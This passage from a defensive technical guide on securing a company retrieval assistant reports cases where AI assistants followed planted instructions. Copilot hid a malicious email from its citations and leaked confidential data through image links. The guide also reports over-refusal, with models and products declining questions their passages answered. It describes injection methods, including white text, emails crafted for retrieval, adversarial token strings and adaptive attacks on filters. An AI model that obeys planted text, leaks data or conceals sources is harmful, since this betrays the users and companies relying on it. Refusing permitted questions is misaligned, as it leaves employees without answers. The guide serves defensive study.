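| 6 March | Måløy reports the attack to Microsoft. |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirms the behaviour. |
| 3 April | Microsoft releases a first mitigation, a new editing mode called "Edit with Copilot". |
| 9 April | Måløy confirms that his original wording no longer works, but succeeds with a new task that alters financial figures. |
| 14 July | Microsoft releases a second mitigation, an upgrade of the underlying model to GPT-5.5. |
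| 15 July | Måløy reproduces the whole chain on the newer GPT-5.6 with modified instructions. |
| 28 July | Måløy publishes after 144 days. The attack still works. |

The first mitigation blocked a particular wording, and the second relied on a newer model being more resistant. Either way, the model still received the source text and the user's request in one sequence. A proof of concept gives little idea of how often the attack would succeed against ordinary users, but it shows that these two fixes were not enough.

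Måløy withheld the complete instructions but described the kind of attack because, he said, organisations can't reduce a risk they have never heard of. He reported no use by real attackers. The Hacker News found no public vulnerability number and no separate Microsoft advisory for the flaw.

He advises customers to treat external documents as untrusted, review attached files before using Copilot, and check its output before sharing it. An ordinary read-through will miss white text, so a reviewer should look at the file's plain text. Checking the output is more promising, at least for figures that someone can compare with the accounts.

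### EchoLeak and ReLeak

The Word attack works only if a user starts a drafting job with the malicious file among the sources. A mailbox is easier to reach, because any stranger can add a document to it by sending an email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Security used this against Microsoft 365 Copilot. They sent an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, it retrieved the email, picked out sensitive information from its context and put it into the web address of an image. The employee's browser fetched the image automatically, sending the information to the researchers' server.

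The email had to get past several controls. Microsoft's classifiers are meant to catch planted instructions, but they missed the email because its instructions were addressed to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. The email was written to be retrieved often, so it was very long, with many sections, each under a heading on a different workplace subject, including leave of absence. Splitting turned these sections into separate passages that matched many kinds of question. The email also included an instruction not to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of its references.

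Ravia calls the central flaw a "scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data that the source has no right to. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and confirmed that it had affected no customers. Ravia says that, to his team's knowledge, no setting available to an administrator could have prevented it. (His company sells protection against such attacks.)

The same research group, by then part of Cato Networks, found three more routes the following year, which Simonovich (2026) published in *ReLeak* on 3 December 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, each again began with an email that Copilot read while handling a normal request and ended with confidential data leaving the company. The data left through an image address that Microsoft's Bing service fetched, a link inside a generated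 file that Microsoft's background software opened, or code that escaped the network restrictions on the environment where Copilot runs it. The researchers didn't demonstrate all three working together.

Copilot refused direct orders but could be made to follow instructions that looked like legitimate requests, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. The researchers reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft patched them between 17 September and 15 November. Cato knew of no affected customers.

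The gateway should block outgoing links and requests. The simplest control on sources is to choose carefully what the assistant can search. Calder Freight's assistant doesn't index email, so a stranger can't get instructions to it by writing to Dana. This also means it can't answer questions about anything people have agreed only by email, but that matters little for a guide to personnel policy.

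### How often planted text is retrieved and obeyed

Many studies of indirect injection place the malicious text directly in the model's context, so they don't test whether a search would find it. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval on 11 public collections of about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents each. For each collection, they took 100 questions, planted one text per question and checked whether it appeared among the top five results.

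Without special preparation, the planted text never appeared. To reach the top five, a planted text *x* must be closer to the question *q* than the fifth-best genuine passage *d*₅ is:

$$\cos(q,x) > \cos(q,d_5)$$

A bare instruction is unrelated to the question, so it ranks below relevant passages. Chang and colleagues then put a short string of tokens in front of the instruction. A program found the string by trial and error, scoring candidates with the embedding model and basing each new round on the best ones. With five to ten tokens, retrieval was nearly perfect in seven of the collections. In two harder collections, strings of around 15 tokens typically achieved retrieval rates above 80%. Finding a string cost as little as $0.21 per question on commercial embedding models.

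In one test, adding a string raised a planted text's similarity to the question from about −0.1 to as much as 0.76. A text scoring 0.76 would rank in the top five if the fifth-best genuine passage scored 0.64, but not if that passage scored 0.82. The same paper reports 0.64 as the average threshold for a medical collection where every attack succeeded, and 0.82 as the average for those questions in a large web collection on which the attack failed.

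The amount of genuine text competing with the planted text made a difference, but the size of the collection made no visible difference. Planted text therefore has an advantage on subjects a company has written little about. Calder Freight has several good passages on parental leave but none on fostering, so a planted text about fostering would face hardly any competition. Writing the missing policy would help Dana and make the attack harder. A minimum retrieval score wouldn't help much, because the attacker's string is designed to score highly.

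An outsider still has to guess which embedding model the company uses and what people will ask. Strings made with the smallest Qwen embedding model worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model, although strings made with OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested. The questions are easier to guess, since employees are likely to ask a personnel assistant about topics such as parental leave.

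The finding that unprepared text never surfaces is less reassuring than it seems, because the planted texts were free-standing instructions with no relevant content around them. The insurer's brochure is about pensions, so it is a relevant result for a pensions search. EchoLeak got its text retrieved using ordinary headings.

Most models followed the planted text once it reached their context. Chang and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters with a planted instruction to answer "Yes" to every question. The success rate was often close to 100%. Models tuned to follow instructions were generally more vulnerable, and larger size gave no protection. In a separate test with several cooperating agents, a single poisoned email got GPT-4o to send out secret login keys in about 80% of trials.

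These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and other measurements are much lower. According to Rai, Khodayari and colleagues found that models complied with web instructions at most 8% of the time. They tested instructions that people had left on web pages, while Chang and colleagues wrote theirs for the test. HiddenLayer's result falls in between, with a newer model, Grok 4.20, failing in nearly 39% of its conflicts with a tool's output. Because results vary this much, an operator can't rely on a rate from somebody else's test. It has to plant harmless test instructions in its own documents and count how often its assistant follows them.

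### Controls before a document enters the index

The first control is a list of approved origins, the folders and systems from which the assistant may take documents. The brochure passes this check because the benefits folder is on the list. Calder Freight should therefore distinguish documents by author as well as location, and keep suppliers' material in a separate folder with stricter rules.

Each document should also have a named owner, who is responsible for its contents and is notified of every change. Keeping ownership current is tedious because people change jobs, so a sensible rule is to have owners confirm their documents once a year and to drop unconfirmed ones from the index. This also removes outdated policies, which probably mislead more employees than attackers do.

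A second person can review changes before the index accepts them. This takes very little work for a staff handbook that changes 20 times a year, but nobody will properly review a team page that people edit 20 times a day. Such pages are better left out of the index or treated as unreviewed. The reviewer should see the extracted text that the model will receive, with the changes marked. A reviewer who sees only the formatted page could approve white text without knowing it.

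Quarantine means keeping a new or changed document in separate storage that the search can't reach until the checks are finished. This only works if the scan runs before indexing. If a scheduled program indexes the benefits folder at midnight and the scan runs at six in the morning, the brochure is searchable for six hours before it is checked.

A provenance label records where a passage came from, who owns the document, which version it is and who approved it. The application can show this label to the model, but the model may disregard it like any other text. Labels are more useful to ordinary program code, which could, for example, keep passages from outside the company out of any context that contains notes on individual disputes. That rule would address Ravia's scope violation, because the model would never receive the insurer's text and the confidential notes together. It would also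 prevent the assistant from comparing the insurer's offer with an employee's circumstances for a personnel officer. The Hacker News quotes a similar view from a June 2026 Microsoft post about AI memory: "Prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary".

When somebody finds a planted instruction, deleting the file does not remove every copy. The index holds passages and embeddings made from the file, and the application may have stored answers or conversations that quote it. If the operator deletes the passages but leaves the file in the folder, the next scheduled run will index it again. Source labels make the cleanup much easier because the operator can search for everything that came from one file. The operator can also use them to find and notify users who received an answer based on it.

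### Scanning passages for instructions

A scanner looks for planted instructions in the text itself. They are hard to tell apart from the many legitimate instructions in company documents. A handbook tells employees to complete a form, and an IT manual may tell them to delete earlier output.

Rai's detector, nokast-secureRAG, tries to tell the difference by reading the retrieved text together with the user's question. It is a small language model, with about 0.5 billion parameters, that runs between the search and the assistant's model. It writes brief reasoning, then labels the text safe, suspicious or malicious. For the training data, Rai had one model write and label 5,233 examples and a larger model relabel them without seeing the first labels. The two models agreed on 95% of the examples, and Rai trained the detector on examples from those.

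The first two columns of results come from 659 agreed examples that Rai kept out of training. The last column comes from 120 pairs in which the same sentence is harmless in one document and an attack in another. A detector gets credit for a pair only if it judges both cases correctly.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Safe text wrongly flagged | Both halves of a pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword patterns | 68.8% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
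| Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.7% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | 90.0% | 69.0% | 9.2% |
| ProtectAI classifier | 88.8% | 7.0% | 54.2% |
| Rai's base model before training | 11.6% | 5.9% | 11.7% |
| nokast-secureRAG | 99.4% | 2.6% | 75.0% |

Prompt-Guard catches nine in ten attacks, but it also flags most of the harmless text. Rai's detector is clearly the best in this comparison, but it has an advantage because the same model wrote its training and test examples, and certain attack phrasings recur in both.

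The detector seems to need the user's question less than its design suggests. When Rai withheld the question, it still caught 98.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of safe text. An operator could therefore probably use a similar detector to scan each passage just once, at indexing, before anyone has asked a question.

Suppose Calder Freight has 20,000 passages, ten of which contain planted instructions. At the rates just given, scanning them without a question would flag all or nearly all of the ten, plus about 760 harmless ones. Reviewing the flagged passages at two minutes each would take almost 26 hours. That is tolerable as a single exercise, since only new passages would need checking afterward. Running the detector on every question is harder to justify. With 1,000 ordinary questions a week, it would wrongly remove the passages for about 26 of them, and each check takes roughly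 0.3 to 0.4 seconds.

The detector did worst on PoisonedRAG, a public set of passages that state false facts in fluent prose, flagging only two of 300 (0.7%). The base model had flagged 14.3% before training, so training had narrowed what the detector catches to instructions. Rai reasonably considers false facts outside its purpose, but an operator who buys a "poisoning detector" might expect it to catch them. He hasn't tested it against attackers who adapt to it, and its training data is entirely in English.

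Måløy raises a more general objection to scanners that use a language model. The scanner has to process the attacker's text to judge it, so, in his words, "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection." An attacker could aim a planted text at the scanner first and the assistant second. Scanning can still help, but this is a reason not to let a scanner's approval replace restrictions on who may add documents.

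### Filtering before the text reaches the model

Source controls also limit who may retrieve a document. Calder Freight's permission filter runs before the application assembles the context. A check on the finished answer would be too late, because the model may already have paraphrased the forbidden passage, and the text may have reached the logs and an outside company that runs the model.

Filtering within the search, rather than filtering its results, can also keep the assistant from missing an answer that the user is allowed to read. Suppose a contractor asks about leave and the search returns five passages, all from the staff handbook, which he may not read. The filter removes all five, and the assistant tells him that it found nothing, even though the passage ranked eighth, from the contractor guide, answers his question. If the search considers only documents he may read, that passage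 ranks near the top.

The filter is only as good as the permissions it uses. Many indexes hold a copy of each document's reading rights, which can be out of date. If an officer leaves the personnel department in the morning and the index updates overnight, she can still ask the assistant about the department's disputes for the rest of the day. When the software splits a document into passages, each passage must also inherit the document's rights. If a folder has been left open to the whole company, the assistant will make its contents much easier to find.

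Permission filtering protects documents from users who aren't allowed to read them, but not from planted text that a more privileged user retrieves. Suppose a contractor can edit the site rules page but can't read the dispute notes. If a personnel officer with access to the notes asks about a dispute at one of the sites, the contractor's text may enter the assistant's context alongside them. He would still need a way to get the contents out, such as a link or a generated file that he can open. EchoLeak and ReLeak both worked this way, using the victim's access instead of the attacker's. Edit rights therefore need as much attention as read rights, particularly for pages that people with wider access rely on.

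### What an authorised user can still extract

The filter decides which passages a user can obtain and places no limit on how many. Somebody with a script can ask question after question and keep the answers. If a user may read *N* passages, each question returns *k* of them, and the search picks at random, then the expected share that *n* questions bring into the context is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^{n}$$

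If a knowledge base holds 2,000 passages and each question retrieves five at random, 400 questions reach about 63% of the passages and 1,000 questions reach about 92%. Real searches return some passages far more often than others, which slows down a careless attacker, but a clever one would use each answer to choose the next question. The attack also requires the model to quote the passages or describe them closely, which an operator can discourage but not rule out.

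How much extraction matters depends on the assistant. Dana can already open the staff handbook, so she gains nothing by extracting it through the assistant. But extraction is a serious problem for a company that sells answers from a private collection, or one whose sales staff can query customer notes but can't download them.

Some attacks don't need the text of a passage. In membership inference, which Mu and colleagues include in their survey, the attacker works out from the assistant's responses whether a particular document is in the knowledge base. At Calder Freight, this could reveal that a named colleague has a dispute on file. Excluding forbidden documents from the search from the start largely prevents this, because they can't then affect the answer. In embedding inversion, the attacker gets hold of the stored embeddings and reconstructs the original text from them. The operator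 should therefore treat a stolen copy of the index like stolen documents, and protect backups accordingly.

### Documents that pass an origin check

An origin check shows where a file came from, so it is little use when the attacker is a trusted person. Suppose an authorised editor of the staff handbook changes 18 weeks of parental leave to 26. The file is in an approved folder, has a named owner and contains no hidden text. It also contains no instruction to the assistant, so a detector like Rai's would almost certainly pass it, just as Rai's passed the false statements in PoisonedRAG. The assistant will quote the new figure and cite the handbook. Among the source controls, only a review by a second person who knows the policy is likely to catch the change.

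Files that the assistant wrote pose a different problem. In Måløy's test, the altered first-quarter report was an ordinary internal document that an employee wrote with an approved tool. The market analysis was no longer present when the report passed the instructions on. According to The Hacker News, Måløy argues that its absence makes the manipulation harder to trace.

One remedy is to give each generated file the label of its least trusted source. A report based on four internal files and one download from the web would then count as external, and so would the next report based on it. But the label spreads quickly. Word can base a draft on up to 20 sources. If 10% of a company's files are labeled external and the sources are chosen at random, a draft based on 20 files has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of avoiding the label. Within a few months nearly everything would be labeled external,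 and employees would learn to ignore the label.

Someone must therefore be able to clear a document after reading its extracted text. For a small knowledge base like Calder Freight's, it is simpler to keep assistant-written files out of the index until an owner has read and adopted them. Even that rule can fail by accident. If Dana's manager copies an assistant's draft, including its white text, into a new document, the new file carries the manager's name and no record of its sources.

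## What grounding rules stop and what they let through

Source controls keep only some bad text away from the model, and the model can also misuse good passages. A grounding rule limits what the model may do with the passages it receives. A complete rule has four parts, some of which an operator can enforce much better than others.

| Part of the rule | What a separate check can do | What depends on the model |
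|---|---|---|
| Answer only from the passages | Test whether the passages support each claim in the draft | Writing from the passages in the first place |
| Cite them | Reject a missing citation, or one to a passage the search didn't return | Choosing the passage that supports the claim |
| Abstain when they are insufficient | Judge the passages before the model writes anything | Admitting a gap that the check missed |
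| Treat them as evidence, never as orders | Remove suspicious or irrelevant text beforehand | Ignoring any instruction that remains |

In the system prompt, all four parts are only instructions, which the model may not follow. *GRACE* (2026), which proposes a training method for grounded answers, observes that the success of prompting a model to abstain depends heavily on the model's existing ability to do so. Calder Freight enforces half of the second part, since its output check confirms that each citation points to a retrieved passage, but the passage may not support the claim it is cited for.

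### Checking an answer claim by claim

The usual remedy is to have another model compare the answer with the passages. Ragas' *Faithfulness*, a page from the documentation of a toolkit for testing such assistants, describes three steps. The checker splits the answer into claims, tests whether each one follows from the retrieved text, and computes

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{claims that the retrieved text supports}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

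Suppose the assistant drafts three sentences for Dana. She can take 18 weeks of parental leave once she has worked for the company for a year. She must give ten weeks' notice in writing. She can split the leave into single days.

| Claim | Cited passage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The leave lasts 18 weeks. | Handbook, length of leave | Supported |
| It requires a year's service. | Handbook, length of leave | Supported |
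| The notice period is ten weeks. | Handbook, notice | Supported |
| The notice must be in writing. | Handbook, notice | Supported |
| Employees can split the leave into single days. | Handbook, length of leave | Unsupported |

The score is 4/5, or 0.8. Dana receives the whole answer if the threshold is 0.7, including the invented rule about single days, but none of it if the threshold is 0.9, even though four of the five claims were right. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a commercial check that blocks answers scoring below the operator's threshold, and suggests starting at 0.7 for conversational assistants.

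The result also depends on what counts as a claim. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a check that treats each sentence as one claim. By that count, two of the three sentences have support, so the answer scores 0.67 and a threshold of 0.7 blocks it. If the model had put the single days into the first sentence, the checker might have passed that whole sentence. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of how people label such errors, warns that a sentence's label can hide a mistake in one of its parts. Partial credit can also change the outcome. The scoring instructions in *WinSyn* (2026), a system for testing company assistants, give half a point when the passages contain related evidence but don't fully confirm a claim. If the handbook allows employees to split their leave without specifying how, Dana's answer scores 0.9.

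Scoring by proportion also favours long answers. The same invented rule in an answer with 20 claims would leave a score of 0.95. For a personnel assistant, it makes more sense to remove each unsupported claim or have the model rewrite the answer. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) filters claims individually, but it scores them based on embedding similarity, so "26 weeks" would probably score almost as well as "18 weeks" against a passage on the length of leave.

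Splitting an answer into claims seems to work well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims by hand and found one that misstated the original answer and three omissions. Mistakes in checking claims against their sources are more worrying. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) reports that its scoring script originally limited cited passages to 1,500 characters. The limit affected 128 of 132 cited claims from one system and none of the 241 from the other, which made the comparison between the systems unfair until the researchers corrected the script.

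That study tests each claim only against the passages it cites and counts every uncited claim as unsupported. AWS's check evaluates all the sources together, so it could pass a correct claim with the wrong citation. Dana would then follow the link and find nothing about her 18 weeks.

Current models can score badly on this measure. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an assistant for research groups, reports that with plain retrieval, retrieved documents supported on average only 29% of the claims in Qwen3.6's answers and 28% in Qwen3.8's. The figures rose to 63% and 54% when the models could choose which passages to read and return to them. Research questions are harder than questions about leave, but an operator shouldn't assume that a model uses the passages it is given.

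### Relevant passages and sufficient ones

Dana's question about fostering leave brings up passages on parental leave and notice that are relevant but don't answer it. A search always returns its best matches, however poor, so the application can't use the fact that it got passages as evidence that they contain an answer.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. The answer doesn't have to be true, so an operator can apply the definition without knowing the right answer, but a handbook page with a false figure can also count as sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels of sufficiency on 93% of 115 test cases.

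*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) distinguishes three ways evidence can fall short. The evidence may cover only part of the question. It may be on the subject but contain no answer, as with fostering. Or the answer may have to be combined from several passages, as when the handbook gives the 18 weeks in one passage and the year's service in another.

Researchers told 12 open-weight models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. Depending on the model, they still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions for which the documents had insufficient evidence. Phi-4, which had the lowest rate, also refused 18.3% of the questions it could have answered. All 12 models are small and more than a year old, but newer work suggests the problem persists.

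In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft. They froze a copy of the game's wiki at 31 March 2025 and wrote 700 questions that it answers and 300 about features documented only later, for which the correct response is to say that the information is missing. The models did so 17.1% of the time without retrieval and 56.4% of the time when given five passages. When the models could ask for up to two more rounds of retrieval, the rate fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed (68.5% to 69.3%). In one case, a model that had correctly abstained then retrieved a passage about a similar creature and answered from it.

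Neither larger nor newer models were reliably better at acknowledging missing information. Cost limited the choice of models, so this may not hold for the most expensive ones. The models could also use their own knowledge, which Calder Freight's rule forbids. A stricter prompt that allowed only the supplied text made models decline many answerable questions as well.

Many of the failures were what Thakur and colleagues call premise denials, in which the model asserts that the thing asked about doesn't exist. These are a particular danger in a personnel assistant. If Dana is told "I found nothing about fostering leave", she will go to the personnel desk, but if she is told "The company does not offer fostering leave", she may not ask, even though the company may just not have written the policy down. The grounding check should count the denial as an unsupported claim, because five passages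 that don't mention fostering leave don't establish that there is none.

Retrieval seemed to have the opposite effect in tests by Joren and colleagues, where Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without it but on 18.6% with it. Part of that drop is desirable, because the figures include questions that retrieval had made answerable. The rest is a failure, because the models often invented answers when the context was insufficient.

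Training a model to abstain can also make it decline questions it could answer. One fine-tuned model in the Minecraft test abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before fine-tuning, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Excessive caution is easy to overlook in ordinary use. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) found in pilot runs that a third of one commercial product's failures were refusals when the answer was in the retrieved text.

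A system can check whether the retrieved passages are sufficient before the model answers, instead of relying on the model to hold back. Chen and colleagues built such a check, called RINSE. Its three small components test whether the passages leave any part of the question uncovered, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether the passages together are sufficient. Given a sufficient and an insufficient set from the same example, RINSE scored the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time on average, compared with 78.4% for a frontier model asked directly and 50% for guessing. It takes 36.5 milliseconds per question. The operator still has to choose a cut-off score, and can't tell from these pairwise results how many of Dana's colleagues it would wrongly turn away.

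Joren and colleagues advise against refusing whenever the context is insufficient, because models gave correct answers in 35% to 62% of such cases. They instead combine the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence, which improved accuracy by 2% to 10% among the questions the model answered. That suits a general assistant, but outright refusal is better for Calder Freight. A correct answer from the model's memory still breaks the rule, because Dana can't check it against company policy.

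### What the rule does against each aim

Grounding works best against off-domain use. No personnel document supports an answer to the chemistry homework, so a claim check should reject the answer even if the domain check let the question through. However, some scoring instructions, including WinSyn's, mark common knowledge as supported, and that includes basic chemistry. An operator that uses the check to limit subjects should delete that exception. Grounding also cannot exclude an unapproved subject that the documents cover, such as investment advice in a pension brochure.

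The grounding check does much less against role override. An assistant acting as an employee's lawyer can argue her case entirely from the handbook and have all five of its claims supported, because the check doesn't test whose side the assistant takes. A poem insulting the company may contain no factual claims. Dividing supported claims by total claims then gives zero over zero, and the operator has to decide how to treat the response.

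Whether a grounding check stops instruction extraction depends on what the checker treats as evidence. Suppose the assistant reveals that it refers individual disputes to the personnel desk. That rule is in the system prompt, which is part of the context, so a checker that uses the whole context as evidence will find full support for the leak. The remedy is to count only retrieved passages. AWS describes this arrangement, with results from the company's own data as the reference source.

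| Claim in the draft | Whole context counts as evidence | Only retrieved passages count |
|---|---|---|
| A rule copied from the system prompt | Supported | Unsupported |
| "26 weeks", which the user asserted earlier | Supported | Unsupported |
| "26 weeks", from a tampered handbook page | Supported | Supported |

The narrower definition can also catch a paraphrased leak, which a search for the prompt's wording would miss. But it would also reject Calder Freight's fixed refusal sentence, which no passage supports, so the application has to let approved replies through. The application also has to act on individual claims rather than the overall score, because a reply with five supported statements and one leaked rule scores 5/6, or 0.83, and passes a threshold of 0.7.

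Operators could easily misconfigure AWS's grounding check. Text marked only as a grounding source skips the service's other filters, including the one for prompt attacks, so an operator that correctly marks its passages as sources may stop scanning them for planted instructions. AWS provides a second label that makes the text subject to both the grounding check and the other filters.

The tampered page in the last row gets full marks under either definition. WinSyn's instructions state that faithfulness measures grounding, not factual correctness. Dana may not be able to spot the problem from the answer's tone either. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), the share of strictly correct answers fell by 21.6 percentage points after the researchers poisoned an assistant's documents, but the share of firmly worded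 answers fell by only 4.3 points. When asked to rate its confidence, the model gave the top rating to 75% of its answers from poisoned documents, down from 95%.

*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) checks each claim's source and correctness separately. This is the right distinction, but checking correctness requires a trustworthy record to compare with. The application could compare the figure with a separate, protected table of leave entitlements if Calder Freight had one, but no comparable record exists for most of the handbook.

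### MINE: selecting relevant text

The rest of the rule, that passages are never orders, is hard to check after the assistant has answered. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) aims to remove planted instructions before the model sees them, without identifying them as instructions. It assumes that genuine evidence is close in meaning to the question and that the sentences within it are close in meaning to one another. An order to write a shoe advertisement, planted in a passage about architecture, is unrelated to both the question and the sentences around it.

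MINE cuts the retrieved text into sentences, merges very short ones, and computes an embedding for each piece. It then looks for the set of pieces with the highest value of

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-s^{2}) - 0.4\,V$$

Here *s* is the cosine similarity between the question and the average of the chosen pieces. The first term grows with *s* and approximates mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *V* is the average squared distance of the pieces from their average, scaled to length 1, so it is small when the pieces are similar.

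Suppose two sentences about parental leave give *s* = 0.8 and *V* = 0.2. The value is 0.51 − 0.08 = 0.43. Adding an unrelated order lowers *s* to 0.7 and raises *V* to 0.5, which reduces the value to 0.34 − 0.20 = 0.14, so it is better to leave the order out.

MINE gives all pieces equal weights and then adjusts them in 20 small steps, each of which raises the value, because trying every possible set would take far too long. It keeps the five heaviest pieces from a short context, or 40 from a long one, and passes them to the model with the heaviest first. It needs no training or access to the model's internals, so Calder Freight could use it with a rented model.

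The researchers tested three open-weight models with five styles of planted instruction. They took the short contexts from an existing set of questions and made the long ones by having GPT-5.4-mini expand 694 of the short contexts to about 4,000 words each. Each cell in the table gives Llama 3.1 70B's share of questions answered correctly, followed by the attack success rate. The adaptive attacker knew MINE's method and all its settings.

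| Defence | Fixed attacks, short contexts | Adaptive attack, short contexts | Adaptive attack, long contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% / 70.5% | 13.7% / 90.2% | 2.9% / 98.9% |
| Repeating the question after the passages | 68.2% / 29.4% | 80.0% / 16.3% | 58.5% / 39.8% |
| Detector trained on labelled attacks | 69.0% / 0.0% | 6.2% / 0.0% | 23.2% / 0.0% |
| MINE | 91.9% / 0.6% | 85.5% / 4.8% | 65.1% / 23.2% |

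The trained detector stopped every attack but often removed the answer as well. MINE barely reduced accuracy when there was no attack, scoring 92.2% compared with 92.5% for the undefended model. Much of its advantage comes from comparing the pieces with one another. Keeping only the five sentences closest to the question let 7.6% of fixed attacks succeed on this model.

The adaptive attacker exploited the assumption about relevance. It wrapped the instruction in text on the document's subject, so that both formed a single piece, and put one such piece at each end of the document. Phan and colleagues call MINE the only usable defence under this attack, which is fair for the defences they compared, but nearly one attack in four succeeded against MINE in long contexts.

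The insurer's brochure is closer to this case than to the shoe advertisement, because an instruction to recommend the insurer's pension plan is relevant to a question about pensions. The attacker needn't know anything about MINE to write it. False facts are deliberately written to be relevant, and Phan and colleagues treat them as a separate problem. Dividing text into sentences can also fail on tables and code. The researchers kept only those long-context questions that a single extract could answer, so the test shows little about answers that need several. In Dana's case, MINE could keep the 18 weeks and drop an exception that appears three paragraphs later.

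### When passages disagree

Suppose Dana's search returns the handbook, which gives 18 weeks, and an old benefits leaflet, which gives 16. Joren and colleagues say that contradictory context may be insufficient, and that context with several plausible answers is sufficient only if it also contains enough information to choose between them. A claim check doesn't detect this problem, because the handbook supports "18 weeks" and the leaflet supports "16 weeks" equally well.

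When passages seem to conflict, the application can often resolve the conflict from what it knows about the documents. It should first check whom each passage covers, because a different figure in the contractor guide is not a contradiction. It should then compare the documents' authority. The handbook should prevail over a leaflet, even one reprinted last week. Dates should decide only between documents of equal standing, such as two editions of the handbook.

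The relevant date is when a rule applies, which may differ from when someone uploaded the file. If Dana's leave starts on 1 March and the department has already uploaded an edition that takes effect on 1 April, an assistant that prefers the newest file would give her the wrong entitlement. The application should take dates and authority from the provenance label, because anyone who plants a page can call it the latest official policy.

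If these rules don't resolve the conflict, the assistant should show both figures with their sources and refer Dana to the personnel desk. But anyone who can add a contradictory page of equal standing can then stop the assistant from answering. Ranking documents by authority prevents people from doing this with leaflets and team pages, but it also lets a tampered handbook override every accurate leaflet. The application should therefore report the disagreement to the owners of both documents even when the ranking has produced an answer, because an old leaflet that still gives the true figure may be the first sign that someone has changed the handbook.

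## What the gateway checks and enforces

Domain checks and claim checks usually run in the gateway, because every request and every answer passes through it. A domain check has to receive the question before the search starts, and a claim check has to receive the draft before Dana does. The gateway can also do things that a check on a single answer can't, such as counting how many questions one person has asked today.

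### Identity, sessions and limits

The gateway first verifies the user's signed credential and rejects the request if the credential is missing, expired or forged. It takes the user's name and groups from the credential, not from the message, so a contractor who types that he runs the personnel department still has only a contractor's reading rights.

Next, the gateway assigns the request to a session. Calder Freight should tie the session history to the user's account and keep it for at least a day. If each chat window were a separate session, a user with six refused requests could start afresh by opening another window.

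Rate limits slow down attacks that need many questions. Suppose each employee has an allowance of 20 questions, which refills by one every two minutes. Dana can ask several questions quickly, while a script soon drops to 30 an hour. That is still 720 a day, so the gateway also needs a daily cap, say 100. By the earlier estimate, 1,000 random searches reach about 92% of a knowledge base with 2,000 passages, and under the cap they take ten days. Rate limits don't stop an attempt that succeeds the first time, and colleagues can get round them by dividing the work among their accounts.

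### Screening the question

Gateway products often run several checks in a row, starting with the one that takes the least computation. Agentgateway, a gateway for AI traffic, applies pattern rules first. If a request passes and the operator has set up an outside moderation service, the gateway then sends the request there. Each check can pass the request, reject it or mask part of it. TrueFoundry's gateway finishes any rewriting, such as removing personal data, before it starts its other input checks in the background. If an operator lets the model begin work while a check is running, the operator has to hold the answer until the check ends.

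A pattern rule looks for listed wording. PromptGate's *Prompt Injection* describes a built-in list that covers orders to disregard earlier instructions, attempts to assign a new role, requests to repeat the system prompt and well-known jailbreak templates. An operator has to update the list as people report new attacks. WSO2's *Guardrails Overview* describes a looser version that uses embeddings to compare a request's meaning with phrases the operator has listed.

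A classifier learns to recognise attacks from labelled examples. The filter described in AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* covers jailbreaks, attempts to override the developer's instructions and, in one of its two tiers, attempts to extract the system prompt. The operator sets its strength and decides whether it blocks a suspicious message or only reports it.

A system prompt and an attempt at role override can look alike, because both tell the model what it is and what to do. The application therefore puts tags around the user's message so that this filter can distinguish it from the system prompt. Two of AWS's programming interfaces don't filter prompt attacks if the tags are missing, so an operator could switch the filter on and still have no protection. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* recommends a new random tag for every request, because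 a user who knew the tag could close it early and put the rest of the message outside the checked part.

### Pattern rules and trained classifiers

Pattern rules are fast, and staff can see exactly which rule blocked a message. But they miss attacks in new wording and block harmless messages that match a pattern. For example, a rule might block Dana for writing, "Please ignore my last question, I meant unpaid leave." In Rai's test on retrieved passages, Protect AI's trained classifier caught more attacks than keyword patterns did and wrongly flagged fewer safe passages.

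Classifiers can also flag harmless prompts because of individual words. NotInject is a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), IBM's Granite classifier flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. For Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, the rates were 0% and 3.5%. Google's ShieldGemma and the classifier that the paper proposes flagged none.

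A perfect score on harmless prompts doesn't by itself show that a classifier works, because one that never flagged anything would also get it. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, while two other systems rejected one and three. The paper attributes their lower counts to more permissive rules, and Llama Guard also rejected more attacks.

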